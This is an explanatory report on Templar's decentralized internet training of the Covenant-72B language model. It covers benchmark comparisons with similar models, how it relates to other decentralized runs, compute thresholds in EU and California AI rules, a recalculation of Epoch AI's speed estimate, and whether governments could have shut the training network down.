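Gauntlet accepted at most 20 peers per round, and the average was 16.9. With fewer peers, each round covered less text, so the run needed more rounds. The team had planned for AdamW's learning rate to fall gradually to a tenth of its peak, but because of the extra rounds they held it steady for 13,500 steps from around local step 80,000. Around step 110,000 the loss stopped improving, and they cut α from 1 to 0.65, which helped. For the last 14 billion tokens they switched to a richer mixture that included instructions, code and mathematics.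 Covenant AI made all of these decisions, while strangers supplied the computing power.

At least 70 peers contributed over the whole run, counting by registration slots on the blockchain. The team treats this as a minimum because a slot can change owners. But one owner can also hold several slots, so fewer than 70 separate people or companies could have taken part.

*Covenant-72B* uses "commodity" to describe the internet links, not the computers. Each peer was expected to have at least eight B200 GPUs, so a full round used 160 or more. Small machines couldn't take part because every peer trained a complete copy of the model. Training typically needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 1.2 terabytes for this model, while the best gaming cards have about 32 gigabytes. Nobody needed permission to join, and participants could rent the hardware instead of buying it, but almost nobody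 already had a suitable computer at home.

Obeidi, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs*, tested a way for smaller machines to join the training. Three of the five authors were at Covenant AI. In their scheme, well-equipped participants train full copies of the model as before, while others form groups in which each member holds some of the model's layers and passes compressed results to the next. They tested it on eight copies of a 512-million-parameter model, each split into four parts. The loss was 2.73 without compression, 2.84 when every copy compressed its internal traffic by 87.5 percent, and 2.82 when only half of them did. Adjusting the learning rates lowered the last two figures by 0.02 each.

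Mixing compressed and uncompressed copies helps because compression biases all the compressed copies' updates in a similar way, and the uncompressed ones dilute the bias. But the team simulated the slow connections, and the increase in loss is about as large as DiLoCo's was over AdamW. If a 72B model were split four ways, each member would also need about 290 gigabytes of memory, so including home computers would require many more parts.

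### How good the model was

*Covenant-72B* compares the finished model with two models of similar size trained in data centres. LLM360 K2 has 65 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, from 2023, was trained on 2 trillion. The table also includes the two earlier internet-trained models, INTELLECT-1 and Consilience. Scores are the percentage of questions answered correctly with no worked examples in the prompt.

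| Benchmark | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 | 44.8 | 31.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 | 71.8 | 55.8 |
| PIQA | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 | 77.4 | 76.1 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 | 43.8 | 35.2 |
| HellaSwag | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 | 70.3 | 63.7 |
| WinoGrande (resolving ambiguous references) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 | 63.3 | 57.0 |
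| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 | 32.7 | 24.2 |

Covenant-72B beats K2 on three of the seven tests and LLaMA-2-70B on two. Its lead on MMLU, the most quoted result, came from the final stretch of training, which used better data. Before that, the model scored 62.5 on MMLU, below both other models.

Covenant AI then trained a chat version on another 14.8 billion tokens of conversations and tasks. It beats K2's chat model on four of 13 tests and LLaMA-2-70B's on eight. The largest differences are in the tests below.

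| Benchmark | Covenant-72B-Chat | K2-Chat | LLaMA-2-70B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 64.7 | 45.5 | 40.7 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 26.3 | 19.1 | 10.7 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) | 63.9 | 79.0 | 52.2 |
| BBH (varied hard reasoning tasks) | 55.0 | 69.8 | 63.2 |
| MuSR (reasoning over long stories) | 39.7 | 46.6 | 48.7 |

On MuSR it falls slightly behind LLaMA-2's 7-billion-parameter chat model, which scored 40.2. Its lead over LLaMA-2 on IFEval may be partly due to the test setup, because the team ran the LLaMA-2 chat models without the conversation format that Meta used to train them.

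These comparisons are weak evidence of how much decentralized training reduces quality. The models differ in their data, tokenizers, training recipes and amount of text, and any of these could move the scores by several points. The team suggests that differences in data and recipe, more than the infrastructure, explain where Covenant-72B loses. That's reasonable, but the same differences could explain where it wins, particularly against a model from 2023. A proper test would be to train the same model on the same text in a data centre, which Sarfi and colleagues consider impractical at 72 billion parameters because of the cost. Their largest controlled comparison used 2 billion parameters, 16 peers and a denser setting than the 72B run, and SparseLoCo ended with a loss of 2.36 against AdamW's 2.34.

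The model was weak by the standards of 2026. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his AI research newsletter (*ImportAI 449*) that people would have been pleased with it in 2023 or 2024 but that it "might be a bit old fashioned in 2026". The gap has since widened. *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026) describes more than 2,000 AI agents using GLM-5.3, a Chinese open model, to rewrite a software product over two weeks. Covenant-72B-Chat was not suited to that kind of work, because it was trained on conversations of at most 8,192 tokens, without examples of extended reasoning.

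### Prime Intellect, Psyche and Pluralis

Three other groups have trained sizeable models over the internet, and each made a different compromise between openness and scale.

| | Templar | Prime Intellect | Nous Research's Psyche | Pluralis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Covenant-72B | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience | Pluralis-8B |
| Parameters | 72.7 billion | 10 billion | 40 billion | 8.6 billion |
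| Tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 0.5 trillion |
| Who could join | Anyone | Chosen partners | Chosen partners | Anyone who passed entry checks |
| Each peer trained | The whole model | The whole model | The whole model | A few layers |
| Method | SparseLoCo | DiLoCo, 8-bit updates | DeMo | Compressed traffic between layers |

INTELLECT-1 used up to 14 machines with eight H100s each. They trained for about 38 minutes between exchanges, which took 8.3 minutes on average, so they spent 82 percent of their time computing. The *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024) acknowledges that the model lagged behind the best ones, which were trained on ten times as much text. Covenant-72B scored much higher, but it is also seven times larger, so the improvement is hard to credit to SparseLoCo.

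Prime Intellect then moved to reinforcement learning, which suits slow connections better because peers can generate attempts at problems without exchanging gradients, while a separate group of machines does the training. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 machines took part in its next project, but INTELLECT-3 went back to a centralized cluster. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes checks on the computations of untrusted peers. These are a more direct defence than Gauntlet's, which judged only the effect of a peer's work. By October 2026 Prime Intellect was offering training, inference and computing as commercial services.

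*Covenant-72B* tested a checkpoint from the first Consilience run. The checkpoint scored 24.2 on MMLU, about what random guessing would give on four-choice questions, and did worse on every test than LLaMA-2's 7-billion-parameter model. *Covenant-72B* described the project as ongoing, and no later results seem to be available, so it would be unfair to treat these scores as a final verdict on DeMo or Psyche.

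Pluralis came closest to using ordinary people's computers. From 14 May to 23 June 2026 it trained Pluralis-8B on 330 contributors' machines, most of them with consumer GPUs. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) describe splitting the model into seven stages, with many machines sharing the work of each. With this split, data for every batch of text has to cross the internet between stages. Uncompressed, each transfer would be 671 megabits and take over three seconds on the 200-megabit-per-second connection Pluralis set as its minimum.

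*Subspace Networks* (2025), earlier work by Pluralis, provided the solution. It restricts what each layer can add to the running result, so a stage needs to send only about 51 numbers per token instead of 5,120, and the next stage can rebuild the rest exactly. Machines working on the same stage also average a random 5 percent of their parameters every 20 steps. Although contributors joined 669 times and left 607 times, the run processed 63 percent as much text per unit of computing power as a centralized cluster of H100s. Its training loss stayed close to that of a centralized reference run, which is better evidence of how much decentralization harms training than anything available for Covenant-72B.

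Avraham and colleagues also call their run permissionless, although a server run by Pluralis decided which machines could join and which stage each would work on. It admitted machines with checks that they were running unmodified software and could keep up. Pluralis's own machines did all the work of the first and last stages and part of the work of the other five. Pluralis could therefore have assembled the whole model in this run, although the design is meant to ensure that no participant ever has it. Templar had fewer entry checks and trained a far larger model, but excluded small machines.

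Adding peers alone would not have solved Templar's problem. Epoch AI estimates that going from one DiLoCo peer to eight wastes the equivalent of a third of the training compute. SparseLoCo has the same weakness. In tests with 50 local steps, its best loss rose from 2.78 with eight peers to 2.88 with 32. Large companies have also kept working on DiLoCo. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) continued that research at Google, which does not need to recruit unvetted contributors.

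### Reception

Clark called the run "a meaningful win" for distributed training and thought such methods could shift power away from a few large laboratories. But he thought it mainly showed that distributed training could produce non-trivial models of vague utility, still far from the frontier. He could imagine models of this kind running on people's own devices while proprietary models dominated the cloud. This seems about right, although the run did nothing to make the 72B model itself suitable for a phone or laptop.

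Jensen Huang's remark reached far more people but contained much less technical judgement. He made it in an All-In podcast episode that Shortform's *Jensen Huang LIVE* (2026) dates to 19 March 2026. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya, a co-host, brought up the run and called it "a pretty crazy technical accomplishment". He apparently gave its size as four billion parameters, since Digital Money Box's *Bittensor (TAO) Surges 28% As Nvidia CEO Huang Praises Open AI Models* reproduces a correction that Templar posted the same day.

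Huang replied by comparing the project to "a modern version of folding@home", according to Stocktwits' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Calls Bittensor Modern ‘Folding@Home’*. Folding@home is a long-running project in which volunteers lend their computers to simulate proteins. Both projects pooled strangers' machines, but Templar paid its contributors and expected them to bring eight of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. Pluralis's run two months later fits the description better.

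## What the runs mean for AI rules based on computing power

Covenant-72B was too weak to pose much risk by itself. Regulators still have reason to care how Covenant AI trained it, because several AI laws identify the most powerful models by how much computing was used to train them. The size of a training run is its total number of FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as multiplications.

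The appeal of this measure is mostly practical. Ansari (2026) explains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that large runs are hard to hide because they need a lot of equipment and electricity, that governments can restrict who gets advanced chips, and that FLOP give regulators a number to use. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) had earlier noted that few companies make the chips, though they expected controls on computing power to become less effective over time.

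Compute is also a better guide to a model's ability than its size. INTELLECT-1 has 10 billion parameters, but Epoch AI estimates that it is about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a much smaller model trained with a similar amount of compute.

Rules based on computing power assume that a large run happens in large data centres owned by a few companies. Each of Templar's peers needed only one powerful server and could be anywhere.

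### The thresholds and Covenant-72B's total

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token: two to make the prediction and four to work out how each parameter should change. For Covenant-72B, this gives:

6 × 72.7 billion parameters × 1.1 trillion tokens ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP

| Threshold | Rule | Covenant-72B's total as a share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | EU: a language model normally counts as general-purpose AI | 480% |
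| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU: the law presumes that the model poses systemic risk | 4.8% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | California: the model counts as a frontier model | 0.48% |

The lowest threshold comes from guidelines on the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* summarizes. Companies that put a general-purpose model on the EU market must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Covenant-72B is well over the threshold, so these duties probably applied to Covenant AI if releasing the model counted as putting it on the EU market.

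Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can also designate models below this threshold as posing systemic risk. These rules became enforceable on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine companies up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

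California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes an approach in which developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while the state checks their claims. New York and Illinois have similar frameworks.

Ansari points out that compute rules rely on companies to report their own totals, but in an open run the company may not know the total. Covenant AI could only estimate how much text its peers had processed, and its total of 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP leaves out the work that Gauntlet rejected. Gauntlet accepted an average of 16.9 peers out of 24.4, so if the rejected peers each did as much work as the accepted ones, the total was about 6.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Covenant-72B is too far below the 10²⁵ threshold for the difference to matter, but in a larger run it could determine whether the total exceeded the threshold.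 Compute would be even harder to measure in Teutonic, Templar's replacement, because its contributors train privately.

*Covenant-72B* describes the run as the largest of its kind in both compute and model size. The claim about compute is right unless Consilience, an earlier run, trained on about twice as much text as the paper lists. Epoch AI puts the largest earlier runs, INTELLECT-1, Consilience and an 8-billion-parameter Pluralis model, between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, and the top of that range is above Covenant-72B's total. Only Consilience could have reached it, because the other two models are too small to have used so much compute on any plausible amount of text. But Consilience's 40 billion parameters and the 1.2 trillion tokens listed in the paper come to only 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

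### Could decentralized training catch up?

A December 2025 analysis by Epoch AI found that decentralized runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. Frontier training was growing more slowly, at 5-fold a year, but its largest runs, such as the one for xAI's Grok 4, were still about 1,000 times bigger. If both trends continued, decentralized training would catch up in about five and a half years, in 2031.

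Epoch AI looked at two earlier networks to see whether growth could last that long. Folding@home peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. At that speed, a 100-day training run would total about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the scale of GPT-4. Bitcoin's network has about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money would buy an AI data centre capable of a 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP run. Epoch AI concluded that decentralized networks had room to grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, enough to sustain the current pace for three to six years, but were unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

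Both comparisons seem generous. Kryś, Sharma and Egan warn in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) that Folding@home's raw speed doesn't translate directly to AI, which involves very different calculations. Bitcoin's specialized machines can't train language models at all, so that comparison only shows how much hardware a successful token can pay for.

Bittensor's token could pay for much less. The network issues about 3,600 TAO a day, worth roughly $940,000 at $262 each, the price TAO fell to after Covenant AI left. If all of this money went to one training run and a B200 cost $4 an hour to rent, it would pay for about 9,800 GPUs. At the speed Templar got from each GPU, they would together be about 60 times slower than the frontier data centres in Epoch AI's comparison.

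A decentralized run can matter to regulators long before it reaches the frontier, because the thresholds don't automatically rise with it. If the computing power used in these runs grew 20-fold a year, one would pass 10²⁵ FLOP about a year after Covenant-72B, and 10²⁶ less than a year after that. Pluralis-8B, however, which finished in June 2026, used only about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, a twentieth of Covenant-72B's total.

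### How fast Templar really was

Epoch AI put Templar's effective speed at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, which looks far too high. *Covenant-72B* gives the amount of text each peer processed and the length of a round, 20 minutes of training plus 70 seconds of communication. From these:

Tokens per round = 192 sequences × 2,048 tokens × 30 steps × 16.9 peers ≈ 199 million

FLOP per round = 6 × 72.7 billion × 199 million ≈ 8.7 × 10¹⁹

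Speed = 8.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP / 1,270 seconds ≈ 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

This is about 13 times slower than Epoch AI's figure, and it fits the other evidence much better. The run started in mid-September 2025 and was still going when Epoch AI wrote about it in late December, but at Epoch AI's speed it would have taken six days. With eight GPUs per accepted peer, that speed would also have required each GPU to run at about three times a B200's maximum speed in the 16-bit arithmetic usual for training.

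Epoch AI's article doesn't explain the figure. It may be a theoretical maximum. If the 24.4 active peers had eight B200s each, their combined top speed in 8-bit arithmetic would be about 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

Templar could have reached the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over four months at Epoch AI's speed, but would have needed more than four and a half years at the lower speed. To reach it in 100 days at the lower speed, Templar would have needed about 17 times as much hardware, or 2,300 B200s, even if adding peers didn't reduce the quality of training. The lower speed also widens the gap between Templar and the frontier data centres from about 300-fold to more than 4,000-fold. It doesn't change Epoch AI's estimate of when decentralized training might catch up, because that estimate depends on the totals of whole runs and not on Templar's speed.

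### What spreading out training does to regulation

Kryś and colleagues say policy discussions often confuse distributed and decentralized training. They call a run distributed if one organization coordinates training across distant data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. They call it decentralized if a community supplies the computers and no central body coordinates them. Distributed training mostly helps leading companies, which struggle to get enough electricity at one site, and it leaves regulators with an obvious company to deal with. Templar was in between, since strangers supplied the computers but Covenant AI ran the project. Kryś and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that no training system was yet fully decentralized.

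Kryś and colleagues' first worry is that decentralized training could spread powerful AI to many more people, especially if companies that now publish their models stop doing so. They suggest judging this by marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what is already available. By that test Covenant-72B added very little risk, because people could already download stronger models for free. They accept that governments may not need to intervene at all if decentralized models stay well behind the frontier and defences improve.

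Authorities could also find it harder to notice training spread across many sites. Templar is a poor example of this problem because it had to attract strangers. Covenant AI advertised the run, and peers registered and received pay on a public blockchain. An outsider could easily see that the run was happening, though not necessarily who was taking part.

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, argues that rules based on size thresholds alone would not work, and that chip registries and whistleblower programs would help. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also favour tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, because the chips come from a narrow supply chain. They think whistleblower programs are likely to work and note strong precedent for them.

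Decentralized training could have benefits too. Kryś and colleagues think it could reduce a few companies' control over AI and let people contribute private data to a model without handing it over. Clark, in *Import AI 439*, calls it a "political technology". He writes that about five companies now determine the frontier of AI, and that pooling computers could let universities, governments and others take part.

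Templar achieved only part of this. Covenant AI published the model under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it, which spreads some power. But the company chose the data and the design, and the peers mostly needed hardware that few people own. The run also didn't test the idea about private data, because almost all the training text came from the public web.

Kryś and colleagues don't think the new methods make chips less important, so they expect export controls to stay relevant. The methods change how developers can combine their computers, but they don't reduce the amount of computing a model needs. Large companies can also adopt any method that works well, and they have far more chips to use it on. Templar supports this view. A full round took at least 160 of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, and matching the frontier this way would have taken more GPUs than in one large data centre,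 because training over slow connections loses some quality.

Mueller (2024) objects to the whole approach in *Rethinking AI Governance*, arguing that "AI" is a loose label for many uses of ordinary computing, so governing it also requires governing data, chips, networks and software. In *It's just distributed computing*, Mueller says this would mean "total control of distributed computing" and proposes regulating specific applications instead.

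Mueller's objection is exaggerated as a description of current law. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP applies to a small number of developers, and the EU can enforce it without controlling everyone's computers. But the objection becomes stronger if large runs stop needing large data centres. Scher and Thiergart, who consider how rival countries could verify each other's compliance with a treaty, write that inspectors might have to monitor even relatively small data centres. That would affect many businesses with no part in frontier AI.

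Regulating applications instead may come too late. A rule about hiring software or medical devices does nothing about a freely available model that is good at hacking until someone uses it.

### Did Templar have an off switch?

Kryś and colleagues also worry that there would be no way to shut down a fully decentralized network if the model it was training turned out to be dangerous. There might be no company to order to stop and no single machine to disconnect. In the networks they describe, the participants coordinate the work, check one another's contributions and carry on when some of them leave.

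What happens to a finished model is partly a separate question. Nobody can recall Covenant-72B now that people have downloaded it, but the same is true of any model with public parameters. Kryś and colleagues add that running an open model at large scale still takes specialized hardware, which gives governments somewhere to intervene.

Templar could have been shut off at several points during training. One was the cloud storage through which peers exchanged their updates. *Covenant-72B* names the provider as Cloudflare. If Cloudflare had closed the accounts, the run would have stopped until the peers moved elsewhere. Other companies offer similar storage, so Templar could have replaced Cloudflare fairly easily, but doing without a storage company would have been much harder. Each peer had to upload its 2-gigabyte update only once, and Cloudflare delivered it to everyone else. If the peers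 had sent their updates directly to one another, each would have had to upload 19 copies per round. At 110 megabits a second, that takes about 46 minutes, more than twice as long as the training in each round. Relaying updates from peer to peer wouldn't reduce the average upload per peer, since a peer would still have to upload every copy that another downloads. A decentralized design would need smaller updates, faster connections or a way to combine updates as they travelled.

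The leading validator, which chose the updates and supplied the checkpoints, was another point of control. Several validators could in principle test the updates and agree on a list, and other peers could store copies of the model. This would take more computing power and coordination, but better design could probably do more to remove this weak point than any of Templar's others.

Covenant AI could have moved to another blockchain, but replacing the token income would be harder. At the assumed price of $4 an hour per GPU, a peer with eight B200s would spend about $770 a day on hardware, which is a lot to ask of a volunteer. Folding@home didn't have to pay people because they could contribute computers they already had. A network that pays in tokens also needs buyers for them, and its peers need a way to exchange them for ordinary money. Governments can regulate the exchanges where they do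 so.

The April 2026 split showed that the network also depended on Covenant AI. A network that no one could shut down would need enough people with the skill and motive to keep training models after its founders left. Public code would help, but someone would also have to take over decisions such as when to change the learning rate.

The dependence on chips is the hardest to remove. A network with a design like Pluralis's is less dependent on any one kind of chip because it can use consumer GPUs, so a government would find it harder to stop by restricting sales of data-centre GPUs. But training Pluralis-8B took 330 contributors' machines 40 days and used only a twentieth of Covenant-72B's compute. At the same average speed, those machines would have needed more than 40 years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP.
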